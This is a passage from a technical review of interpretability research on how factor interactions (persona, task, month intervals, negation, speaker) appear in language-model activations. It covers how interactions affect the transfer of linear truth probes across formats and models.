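The second analysis let the slope for length differ by persona. In every comparison, the probability of ranking a random pair of responses correctly then fell below 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Using a single slope is an additive assumption because it requires length to have the same effect under every persona. If two personas have different true slopes, correcting both with the same slope leaves a difference between them that grows with length, and a classifier can mistake this difference for a constant persona effect.

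The safer conclusion from the drop to chance is that the first analysis could not separate the effects of persona and length, not that the persona had no effect. If a persona makes responses longer, correcting for length removes that part of its effect. Fitting a separate length slope for each persona can also absorb a constant shift when all the responses are of similar length. If the correction also gives each persona its own intercept, the average residual is the same for every persona by construction.

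One result held up in a later analysis that also corrected an inconsistency in how the experiment extracted its data. It concerns the kurtosis of the singular values, which is high when a few of them are far from the rest. Computed on the change between reading the prompt and generating the response, this kurtosis shifted steadily with persona intensity. The rank correlation was 0.67, and the baseline differed from the third of the five levels by 1.41 standard deviations. The preprint reports that this shift is separable from the effects of verbosity. Since the result emerged only at the fourth stage of the analysis, new prompts with matched response lengths would be a stronger test.

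## Calendar arithmetic, task inference and factual recall

The interval between two months has an agreed formula, so a researcher can work out in advance which term of the decomposition must contain it and then check. Arora and colleagues did this with sentences in which a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and a period of the same length runs from May 13 to a month that the model has to supply, in this case July. It is hard to say how a model ought to represent persona or deception, because neither has such a formula.

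The prompt gives three months, A, B and C, numbered here from 0 to 11. It doesn't state the interval B − A, so the model has to infer it and add it to C. The answer is D = C + B − A, modulo 12.

The grid contains all 1,728 combinations of three months, in ten versions that differ in the addressee's name, the word for the event and the day of the month. Every version has the same number of tokens. Arora and colleagues split the activations of each version separately and then averaged the results. Each cell of a grid therefore holds a single activation and has no within-cell remainder, but the ten versions show whether a pattern recurs when the wording changes.

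Arora and colleagues got their main results from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They recorded the activation at the last token after each layer. The model's first choice was correct for 62% of the prompts. The correct month was among its top three choices for 85%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They mostly report top-three accuracy because it varies less with the length of the interval.

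### Why the answer needs a three-way interaction

If A is fixed at March and B runs through the twelve months, the interval B − A (mod 12) takes each of its twelve values once. Any function of the interval therefore has the same average over B whichever month A is, so the main effect of A is zero. The same argument applies to B, so all the function's variance lies in the AB interaction.

The answer D depends on one more factor. If any two of the three months are fixed and the third runs through the year, D takes each of its values once. Averaging over any single month therefore removes all dependence on D, so D cannot contribute to the main effects or the pairwise interactions, only to the three-way interaction ABC. In a "year" of two months, B − A would be the exclusive-or of A and B, so the calendar problem is a larger version of the case in which main effects capture nothing.

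The additive approximation may still contain enough information to solve the problem. If the main effects show which months the prompt mentions, a later layer could compute the interval from them. The algebra shows only that the main effects don't contain the interval as a separate variable.

### The Fourier test

The AB interaction could also contain things other than the interval, such as a response to one particular pair of months. To measure how much of it depends on the interval, Arora and colleagues used a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites the interaction as a sum of waves over the two months:

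ĥ(k, m) = Σ h(A, B) · exp[−2πi(kA + mB)/12], summed over all A and B

Here h(A, B) is the interaction vector for months A and B, and k and m are the frequencies of the two waves. If h depends only on the interval B − A, the sum is zero unless k + m is a multiple of 12. The "mode fraction" is the share of the total squared length in the coefficients where k + m is a multiple of 12, so it equals 1 when the interaction depends on the interval alone. Equivalently, it is the proportion of squared length that remains when each interaction vector is replaced by the average over all pairs of months with the same interval.

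Random vectors would give a mode fraction of about 0.09, because 11 of the 121 possible frequency pairs meet the condition. There are 11 × 11 pairs because an interaction averages to zero over each of its factors, which removes the zero frequencies. For the three-way interaction, the corresponding test is for dependence on D. Of the 1,331 frequency triples, 11 meet that condition, so random vectors would give about 0.008.

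In Llama-3.1-8B, all three pairwise interactions scored far above chance. AB depended strongly on B − A, BC on C − B, and CA on A − C. The three-way interaction had little order until layer 17, then became organized by the answer around layer 18. BC and CA began to lose their order at about the same depth, while AB kept it through the rest of the network.

Arora and colleagues also computed variance shares, which they call energy fractions, because vectors can be perfectly ordered and still be too short to matter. The share of AB peaked at layer 15 and began to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the share of ABC rose steeply. The activations appear to shift there from encoding the interval to encoding the answer.

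Prompts that repeat a month could have distorted both measures. At layer 15, with one wording, the AB vectors averaged 7.4 in length when A and B were the same month and 2.3 when B came seven months after A. Arora and colleagues kept these prompts when computing the interactions, because dropping them would have unbalanced the grid, but left them out of the main measurements of order and variance. Including them raised the mode fractions, but the sequence across layers was similar.

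### Removing and keeping the terms

Arora and colleagues then intervened on the last token, one layer at a time. Each ablation removed one interaction, and each substitution kept only the overall mean and one interaction, without the main effects.

| Interaction | Ordered by | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | B − A | Large loss of accuracy around layers 15–17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then falls sharply |
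| BC and CA | C − B and A − C | Hardly any change at any layer | Accuracy falls sharply from about layers 14–15 |
| ABC | The answer, from about layer 18 | Large loss of accuracy after layer 17 | No better than the mean alone before layer 17, above the unmodified model afterwards |

The substitutions need a control because they change only the last token's activation. If that happens early enough, later layers can still get the months from the other tokens in the prompt. Arora and colleagues therefore also replaced the activation with the mean alone, and judged each interaction by what it added to that baseline.

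The most surprising result is that accuracy rose when only the mean and ABC were kept. By the later layers, the main effects and pairwise interactions at the last token were unnecessary for the answer and apparently made it less accurate. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other interactions may interfere with the computation in the last few layers. But the substitution also discards the main effects, so it can't show which of the discarded terms lowered accuracy. It is also not a practical way to improve a model, because computing the three-way term for one prompt requires knowing its months and running the rest of the grid.

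Another experiment tested whether the main effects in the middle layers were enough for the model to compute the interval. Arora and colleagues removed the AB interaction at layer 15, ran the rest of the model, and decomposed the later activations again. The three-way interaction no longer rose at layer 18. Some of its order returned in later layers, but its variance share stayed well below normal. The main effects of all three months were still present at layer 15, so the later layers evidently rebuilt little of the interval from them.

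The averages that recover an interaction can also steer the model. Arora and colleagues averaged the vectors for each interval and added the difference between two of these averages to the activation. This pushed the prediction towards the month shifted by the corresponding amount, most strongly between layers 15 and 17. The same procedure with averages for each answer worked from layer 18 onwards.

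### Orderly interactions that the model barely uses

Removing BC or CA hardly changes the answer, although a researcher looking only at the geometry might well conclude that the model uses C − B and A − C.

Control prompts suggest that merely mentioning several months together is enough to produce the unused order in the pairwise interactions. In one control, the model only had to name the month after C, and in another it had to repeat the second of three dates. Neither task requires an interval, yet the pairwise interactions could still be strongly ordered by the differences between months, although their variance shares were small. The three-way interaction was close to zero and showed almost no order. It was also negligible in a third control, which replaced the months with twelve fruits. The three-way interaction thus seems to appear only when the model has to work out the answer.

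The main pattern recurred in seven base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. It also held for weekdays and musical notes, and for clock hours in the Llama models. In every case, removing AB caused damage at an earlier layer than removing ABC, though in the Gemma models the change from one to the other was spread over several layers.

The interval carried over from clock hours to months. When Arora and colleagues replaced AB in the month prompts with the corresponding vectors from prompts about clock hours, the Llama model kept its accuracy. The reverse transfer, from months to hours, lowered accuracy below that of the unmodified model. Direct transfer of ABC was unreliable, but it worked much better after they fitted a rotation between the two sets of vectors and tested it on other wordings. The model may therefore represent intervals in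 a fairly general form and answers in directions more specific to the subject.

These results all come from a problem with an exact cyclic answer, which Arora and colleagues chose partly because it made the test possible. The results show that a large language model can depend on interactions that main effects can't capture, but not how often models do so on less artificial problems.

### Task vectors and the additive case

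Main effects are sometimes enough. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) studies how a model infers its task from the preceding text. Researchers often represent a task by averaging a model's activations over many prompts for it. This average, called a task vector, is the task's main effect once we subtract the overall mean.

Yan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences from three hidden sources, so that they knew the correct prediction at every step. They used three kinds of source:

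- A biased die, which produces each token independently of the others.
- A Markov chain, in which a table gives the probabilities of the next token for each current token.
- A noisy linear rule, which turns inputs into outputs.

The factors are the source, which plays the part of the task, and the current token. At the end of a long sequence, the within-cell remainder was at most 2.5% of the variance for dice, 7.1% for Markov chains and 8.4% for linear rules. Nearly everything else in the activation depended on the source, the current token or their combination. For the first two kinds of source, the interaction made up these shares of the variance between cell averages:

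| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Markov chains | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

For the linear rules, which needed a 16-layer model, the interaction share was below 0.001 at layers 4 and 6 and rose to 0.117 at layer 14. The additive account therefore fits extremely well for dice and well in the earlier layers of the other two models, but it fails in the last layers of the Markov model.

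Yan and colleagues don't regard this breakdown as a genuine interaction between task and token. They found that the model's output scores for the next token accounted for essentially all of it, and concluded that the late layers were devoted to computing the prediction. That explains well where the interaction comes from, but it is still an interaction in the sense of the decomposition, because the next-token probabilities in a Markov chain depend on the combination of table and current token.

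A rough calculation supports this reading. Three tables and six tokens give 18 cells, each with its own independently drawn set of probabilities. If the activation contained only these probabilities, the variance between cells would divide on average in proportion to the degrees of freedom, which are 2 for the table, 5 for the token and 10 for the interaction. The interaction would then account for 10/17 of the variance, or 59%, compared with the 51% measured in the last layer.

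The other two cases fit the same explanation. The next roll of a die does not depend on the current one, so the correct prediction is a main effect of the die, and the interaction never exceeds 1.3%. A linear rule multiplies its weights by the current input, so its prediction requires an interaction, which appears in the later layers. In these models and in the calendar study, the interaction grew where the model was computing an output that depends on a combination of factors.

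The models also used the task vectors. Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that lay along these vectors with a random mixture of the three, then compared the model's output with the correct prediction for that mixture. The intervention reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice, and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. Early in a sequence, when several sources were still plausible, the unmodified activations also lay between the task vectors, with weights that closely matched the correct Bayesian probability of each source. The main effects here therefore gave directions that could be used both to measure the model's graded belief about the source and to change it.

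Larger models may treat some personas in a similar way. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas and fitted its activation as a mixture of three persona vectors. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. They did not intervene on these vectors, and the experiment did not cross persona with another factor, so it provides little evidence about interactions.

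### What the task vectors leave out

Averages over familiar tasks can miss what a model does with unfamiliar ones. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues drew 90% of the training sequences from three main sources and the rest from a larger pool of rare ones. With enough rare sources, the models learned to predict sequences from sources absent from training, largely through directions almost perpendicular to the three main task vectors.

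Interventions separated the two abilities. Removing the task-vector directions reduced the benefit of context by 84% to 211% on the main sources, but by at most 13% on new ones. A 100% reduction means that context no longer helped. Removing the other directions reduced the benefit by 85% to nearly 100% on new sources and by at most 4% on the main ones. A larger interaction term would not have fixed the original grid, because the grid had no levels for the new sources.

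The additive account failed for a different reason in a fourth setting. Each sequence contained a balanced string of 20 brackets, scattered among random background tokens. Predicting the next bracket can depend on brackets far back in the string. At positions that required long-range matching, grouping the activations by the last three brackets left nearly all the variance unexplained. Grouping them by the running difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets left 58% to 84% unexplained, while grouping them by the complete sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%.

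The missing information was thus in the within-cell remainder, and recovering it required a different factor, not an interaction between the original ones. Yan and colleagues found that their account still worked for Markov chains that depend on the last ten tokens, provided that the analysis used a ten-token window. The bracket strings have no fixed limit on how far back they depend. Someone who knew less about the data might see a tiny interaction share and miss that the factors explained little in the first place.

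### Words and their grammatical classes

Experiments on natural language give a better idea of the typical size of interactions, though only for the factors measured. *Everyone Was Right* applied the decomposition to 78 words that occur both as nouns and as verbs, and to 49 nouns that occur both as subjects and as objects. Each word occurred at least ten times in each class. The six models tested had between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

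At layer 0, before the model has combined a word with its context, the interaction accounted for 0.1% to 0.9% of the variance between word-and-class averages. The share has to be small there because a word starts with much the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb. At the deepest layer, the share was 10% to 24% for nouns and verbs and 5% to 9% for subjects and objects. For all these figures, each dimension was first scaled to the same variance, and the results were corrected for noise by comparing two halves of the data.

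The word itself had the largest effect throughout, accounting for 66% to 85% of the variance between averages in the noun and verb comparison. The main effect of grammatical class accounted for only 4% to 8%, less than the interaction. So although the additive approximation looks good overall, dropping the interaction would discard more of the information about how a model represents nouns and verbs than it kept.

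The shares are much smaller when measured against all the variation between individual tokens. The interaction then accounted for 2% to 8%, the class effect for 1% to 3%, and context-specific variation for 56% to 72%. The same interaction can therefore be reported as 24% or 8%, depending on whether the denominator includes the within-cell remainder.

Probes could still distinguish noun uses from verb uses after the main effect of word class was removed. The researchers used averages to find the direction shared by all nouns and verbs, removed it from every activation, and then trained a separate probe for each word. In the largest model of each family, the probes were right 90% and 94% of the time, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. For subjects and objects, they reached 80% and 84%. These results do not establish that the model uses the remaining information, and a separate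 probe for each word is more flexible than a single direction.

An interaction can also arise when the training data contain none. In the same paper's artificial-language experiments, some small networks were trained on purely additive data but used a nonlinear activation function that sets negative values to zero. At the widest layer, the test detected an interaction in 45% of these runs, compared with an expected false-positive rate of 5%. The interaction's median share was only about 0.6%. A linear network can't produce this effect, because it turns additive inputs into additive outputs. A small but statistically reliable interaction is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something specific to a combination.

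### Facts and question formats

The largest interaction share outside these synthetic problems comes from factual recall, but it describes a model's outputs rather than its activations. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a model that knows a fact can retrieve it equally well in different formats, such as naming the capital of France, choosing it from a list, or judging whether a statement about it is true.

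The study tested OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, on 230 facts in up to six formats, with ten paraphrases of each fact and format combination. For each prompt, it took the probability the model gave to the first token of the correct answer, adjusted it for the chance of guessing correctly, and split its logarithm into a fact effect, a format effect, an interaction between the two, and variation between paraphrases.

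| Stage of training | Format | Fact | Interaction | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| End of main pretraining | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Final instruction-tuned model | 3% | 35% | 23% | 39% |

Early in training, the model's success depended mostly on whether it could handle the format. As it learned the formats, differences between facts mattered more, and so did the interaction between fact and format (which facts it could retrieve in which format). If every cell had all ten paraphrases, noise would account for only about 3 of the interaction's final 23 percentage points, so most of the interaction is real.

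The size of the interaction still depends on the scale. Without the adjustment for guessing, the interaction share in the final model was 41%. Logarithms also magnify differences between very small probabilities, so a few complete failures can contribute a lot of variance. The logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero, so an easier format can't help much with a fact that the model already retrieves with near certainty. Even if the fact and the format contributed purely additively to an activation, the logarithmic scale could create an interaction in the output. The 23% therefore isn't directly comparable with the shares for word representations.

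Elhelo and colleagues also looked for a cause inside OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. For each combination of a fact and a format, they trained a mask to select a small set of attention heads and neurons to switch off. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, switching these off cut accuracy on the chosen combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

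The training procedure rewarded masks for having such specific effects, so the result shows that format-specific parts exist, but not that they hold everything the model knows about a fact. The model seems to have other ways to recall one. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the parts for a format, Gemma-2-9B lost 12% to 30% of its accuracy at naming the country a landmark is in if it could reason step by step, compared with 20% to 72% if it had to answer directly.

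## True and false statements: negation, speaker and probe transfer

Safety researchers want to read from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. They have to train a probe on statements they can check, then rely on it for others that may differ in topic, wording or speaker. The probe's accuracy on those other statements depends on how truth interacts with these factors in the activations.

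### Alice, Bob and "not"

The safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that a language model that linearly represents two features may well represent their exclusive-or too, even if the model has no obvious use for it. Sam Marks, another safety researcher, thought this absurd and set out to refute it in January 2024, but his experiment led him to conclude that Shah was right.

The experiment used about 1,500 sentences that place a city in a country, some true and some false, together with their negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the sentences and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The grid has three factors with two levels each: speaker, negation and truth. Marks recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final period, trained linear probes on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the other 20%.

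One of the probes was for detecting "Alice exclusive-or negated", which is true of Alice's plain sentences and Bob's negated ones. This variable is a pure interaction of speaker and negation and has no obvious use to a model, but the probe was almost perfect. Marks got similar results with other material, including random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

A linear probe can reach 75% accuracy here without any interaction between speaker and negation. If a model represents these two features along separate directions, the probe can add them and apply a threshold to compute "Alice or negated". This matches the exclusive-or in three of the four cells and fails only on Alice's negated sentences. No linear probe can do better if the four cell averages contain only main effects, so only accuracy above 75% is evidence of an interaction.

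Marks also subtracted the average activation of the negated sentences from each negated sentence's activation, and did the same for the plain sentences. This removed the main effect of negation, so a probe could no longer detect "not" and the "or" strategy stopped working. A probe could still read the exclusive-or, however.

But the interaction was much weaker than the main effects. Negation appeared along the first principal component of the activations (the direction with the most variance) and the speaker along the third, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth component on. The exclusive-or was also absent from a copy of the model whose weights Marks had shuffled. The words "Alice" and "not" were still readable there, but the probe for their exclusive-or did no better than 75%. The interaction therefore depends on something the model learned, not just on passing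 two features through many random layers.

A replication in the comments on Marks's post was less successful. It used a different model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, with the speaker and the sentiment of the review as factors. Probes classified each factor with over 90% accuracy, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two varied by layer and was at most 75%. The commenter expressed low confidence in the result. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70M, a very small model, accuracy on the exclusive-or exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at training step 16,000.

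Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general method of reading such scores against a floor and a ceiling. The researcher chooses as the floor a score that simple information can achieve, and as the ceiling the score that all the available information can achieve, then reports how much of the gap the probe covers. With the "or" probe as the floor, Marks's result covers nearly the whole gap and the Amazon replication covers none of it. The evidence therefore supports exclusive-or features in some models and for some pairs of features, but not for arbitrary pairs.

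### How an interaction affects transfer

An interaction can spoil a probe even if the model never uses it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on data in which b never changes, then applies it where b has its other value. Code both factors as +1 or −1, and write the main effect of a as a·M and the interaction as ab·G, where M and G are vectors of lengths m and g. Half the simple effect of a is then

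M + G when b = +1, and M − G when b = −1

A probe that learns the first direction meets the second when b changes. The inner product of the two is m² − g², because the cross terms cancel. If M and G are orthogonal, both vectors have squared length m² + g², and the cosine between them is

(m² − g²) / (m² + g²)

This connects transfer to the Sobol indices. In a balanced two-factor grid, m² is V(a) and g² is V(ab), so the cosine is twice the ratio of a's first-order index to its total index, minus 1.

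When M and G are orthogonal, the cosine is also the factor by which the gap between the two classes shrinks along the probe. The table shows the results for a training gap of five standard deviations and noise that is the same in all directions. AUC is the probability that a random true example scores higher than a random false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and almost exactly 1 for this probe on its training data.

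| Length of interaction relative to main effect | Cosine | AUC at the other level of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 0.09 |

An interaction half as long as the main effect hardly affects the probe, but one of equal length reduces its performance to chance, and a longer one makes it systematically wrong. Accuracy can drop before AUC does, because the main effect of b may shift all the scores and leave the threshold in the wrong place.

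Marks's probes fit this pattern. A truth probe trained on Alice's sentences worked well on Bob's, but one trained on sentences without negation did poorly on negated ones. The interaction between truth and speaker is therefore probably short compared with the main effect of truth, while the interaction between truth and negation is probably long. A probe may be able to decode both interactions perfectly, so decoding an interaction does not show whether it will harm transfer.

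Small interactions can also add up. Suppose n features are constant in training and then all change at once, and each has an interaction with a of length g, orthogonal to the others. Then g² in the formula becomes n·g². A single interaction one fifth as long as the main effect has little effect on the cosine, but ten of them lower it to 0.43 and 25 lower it to zero. This may be one reason probes often work on a new topic but fail on text that differs from the training data in many ways.

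The remedy is to vary b in training. On a balanced grid, a difference in means gives M alone, which works equally well at both levels of b when M and G are orthogonal. But researchers can vary only the factors they have thought of.

### Explanations for exclusive-or features

Marks found the result puzzling partly because N features have about 2^N exclusive-or combinations, far more than a model could specifically learn to represent. Later discussion produced several explanations.

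Interference is perhaps the simplest explanation for an interaction between speaker and negation. A model computes many features with the same attention heads and neurons, so it may encode the speaker slightly differently when the sentence contains "not". LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions at each position, and a probe can detect a small difference if it is systematic. One commenter passed artificial features through ten random networks and found that the features' exclusive-or became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. The small networks in *Everyone Was Right* also developed weak interactions when trained on purely additive data.

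The computation might instead be useful, because "not" changes what the rest of a sentence implies and a model could benefit from combining it with many other features. Early layers might compute more combinations than later layers need, since it isn't yet clear which ones will matter. Marks gave most weight to a mixture of the two ideas, in which the model computes many useful features that correlate slightly with combinations such as "Alice and negated", and a probe adds up these weak signals.

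The experiments don't decide between these explanations. The shuffled network counts against pure chance, but it can't distinguish learned interference from useful computation, because shuffling the weights would remove both. Removing the exclusive-or from the activations and observing the output would better test whether the model uses it, but Marks did not run this test. In the calendar study, Arora and colleagues found well-ordered interactions that the model hardly used.

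Both explanations predict that a combination will usually have less variance than the features it combines, because interference is a side effect and a combination that is seldom useful gets few of the model's resources. This would explain how exclusive-or features can be common while probes still transfer.

A toy model in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) illustrates the argument. Newgas trained small networks to compute "and" for every pair of 100 inputs, with only three active at a time. Each neuron came to respond to all the inputs, and a linear readout could then approximate any function of two inputs, including exclusive-or. But the readout for exclusive-or needed larger weights. Using the weights Newgas reports for the four classes of neurons, the exclusive-or readout vector is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input.

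If b never changes in training, a probe can fit the labels using either a or the exclusive-or of a and b. The usual penalty on large weights only partly favors a, and this preference would reverse if the model encoded the exclusive-or more strongly than a. Some models do encode it more strongly when a and b are truth and negation.

### Truth and negation

A sentence that places a city in a country is true if the two match and the sentence isn't negated, or if they don't match and it is. Truth is therefore the exclusive-or of match and negation. Match is likewise the exclusive-or of truth and negation, so it is a pure interaction in a grid of those two factors. If a model's activations encode that Paris and France belong together but don't yet account for "not", a probe that treats this match as truth would be right about every plain sentence and wrong about every negated one.

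Much of the recent work uses a model of activations that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024. With τ equal to +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and p equal to +1 for plain and −1 for negated ones, it can be written as

activation = mean of its set + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

This is a two-way analysis of variance with different terminology. The general truth direction t_G is the main effect M, and the "polarity direction" t_P is the interaction G. The method removes the main effect of negation when it subtracts the set means.

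Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured these directions in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing each fact in all four forms. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the truth directions for plain and negated statements was −0.415. If these two directions are equally long (equivalently, if M and G are orthogonal), the interaction is about 1.6 times as long as the main effect and accounts for 71% of the variance due to truth. With equal noise in all directions, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.19 on negated statements, so it predicts the reversal but underestimates its size.

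The general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements, although it corresponds to the smaller term. Averaging over both kinds of sentence therefore worked well for finding truth, but it left out most of how the activations changed with truth. Vicidomini also computed the principal directions of the differences between true and false sentences, mixing plain and negated pairs. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. This follows from the algebra, since such a mixture has variance g² along G and m² along M, and g is smaller than m.

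The balance between the two terms changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but their AUC on negated statements was close to zero between layers 4 and 10 and became high by the middle layers. At layer 7 the interaction direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the general direction explained more. If we use these percentages as estimates of g² and m², the cosine is roughly −0.6 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12.

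Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture whether a sentence is negated. That can't be the whole explanation, because negation is constant within the negated test set, so a probe for it would have an AUC of 0.5 there. An AUC near zero requires a feature whose relation to truth reverses with negation, and the match between city and country is the obvious candidate. On this reading, the early layers retrieve which country the city is in, and later layers apply the "not".

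Larger or newer models seem to handle negation better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting an AUC above 0.5 as success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. In a control using Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes trained and tested on the same topic had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

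The criterion, an AUC above 0.5, is lenient. A difference in means meets it when the main effect of truth is longer than its interaction with negation. The trend with model size is harder to interpret. Bao and colleagues chose the layer that best separated true from false statements, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, Poulis and colleagues found the two terms about equal at layer 12. A somewhat later layer might well have given better results.

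Other work found that negation causes few problems. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negating the statements in a widely used true–false dataset did not change the AUC of linear or nonlinear probes. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger's model to Qwen3-32B with statements about cities, Spanish–English translations and the negations of both, 354 of each kind. The general direction perfectly separated true from false among both plain and negated statements.

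The same direction had an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 new statements in each of 15 models. But a monitor must raise few false alarms, which is a stricter test. The direction detected a median of 50% of the target statements at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 76% at a rate of 5%.

### Conversations, instructions and harder statements

Negation is the best-studied factor that interacts with truth, but there are others. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true or false statements into short conversations in which an assistant makes the statement. They call the false statements lies, though lying also depends on what the speaker believes. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B, and subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before training or testing a probe. This removes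 the main effects of format and topic, so those effects cannot explain any failure of the truth direction to transfer.

Probes trained on single statements worked quite well on conversations that ended with the statement, but very poorly when small talk followed it. This failure looks different from the negation failure. The activations of longer conversations were much less spread out in the plane that best described the short ones, which suggests that the last token carried little information about truth. In the algebra above, M and G would then be nearly parallel and of similar length, so M − G would almost vanish.

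Ichmoukhamedov and Martens got much better probe transfer to longer conversations by ending each one with a fixed request to judge whether it contained a lie. A request to count letters also helped, but less. Part of the gain therefore came from giving every input the same ending, and the rest presumably from prompting the model to retrieve the truth value. Transfer between the short formats became slightly worse.

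Asking a model to judge whether a statement is true also changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether simple factual statements were correct, the truth direction was almost orthogonal, at many layers, to the one for the same kind of statements without a request. Directions for differently worded requests were much more alike. So truth interacts strongly with the presence of a request, but less with its wording.

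Transfer also depends on how the model works out the answer. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements generalized to sentences joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, although "or" was harder on three topics. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. True and false statements about the longer lists were therefore separable, but along a different direction. In sums with three operations, even a probe trained on such sums separated true and false answers poorly.

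The kind of fact also affects how well a single direction separates true from false statements. Vicidomini tested 250 pairs of sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of facts with false alternatives, and found an AUC of 0.792 for a single direction and 0.854 for a full linear probe. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the single direction fell to 0.638, while the full probe reached 0.841. A full probe can combine several directions, so we would expect the gap to widen if the effect of truth differs between kinds of fact.

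Some of these differences may reflect what the model knows. In Vicidomini's test, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact facts. If a model has never learned a fact, its activations can't depend on whether the researcher labeled the statement true or false, so whether the model knows the fact becomes another factor that interacts with truth.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, address this by adding a third class. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and words, and also statements about invented ones, which a model can't know to be true or false. In tests on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the statements about invented things as one or the other. These probes also transferred poorly between subjects.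 Probes trained on all three classes did better.

A factor with three levels can have a main effect that spans two dimensions, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found roughly this. Their directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. On a measure that equals 1 for a single axis and 2 for two equally important ones, their best method scored 1.93. This is partly because of the training, in which each direction also had to separate its own class from the invented statements. The result still shows that a grid with only two levels can hide part of a main effect as well as interactions.

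### Using the truth of a statement

A truth direction that transfers well may still not affect the model's answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this by adding each direction to the activation just before the word that makes a statement true or false. They measured how much this changed the probability of the correct word, compared with a random word of the same length. The standardized effect was 0.155 for a plain difference in means, 0.411 for a method based on Bürger's model and 0.439 for their own probe. The method based on Bürger's model found a direction that influenced the output even though its classifications transferred poorly.

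Negated statements show the opposite gap, where a probe can read whether a statement is true but the model answers poorly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether statements about geography were true. (Post-training turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant.) In every model, probes at the end of the prompt read the truth of negated statements with a score at or near the maximum, but several base models gave poor answers, which post-training corrected.

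To locate the change, Laubrock combined lower layers from one version with upper layers from the other, and exchanged activations at selected tokens. The correction depended on weights in the middle layers. By the middle of the network, it was found at the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the statement's own activations also contributed in all four models Laubrock traced, strongly in one. The base models thus already contained the information a probe would test for, and training mostly changed how the later tokens used it.

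## Persona and task in the same prompt

A role prompt such as "As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings" gives a language model both a persona and a task. If the two make separate contributions to the activation, a researcher can measure a persona's contribution on one task and apply it to another. An experiment from May 2026 tested this for prompts of the form "As X, do Y" in three small instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Qwen-2.5-3B). In some layers, the two contributions were almost perfectly additive, but much of the persona's influence on the answer came from positions in the prompt other than where this was measured.

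Each pair of a persona and a task required four prompts, with these activations:

| | Baseline task | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline persona | h(B, B) | h(B, Y) |
| Persona X | h(X, B) | h(X, Y) |

The baseline persona was "a thoughtful person", and the baseline task was to advise someone facing a difficult decision. Three differences then describe the pair:

- The persona shift is P = h(X, B) − h(B, B).
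- The task shift is T = h(B, Y) − h(B, B).
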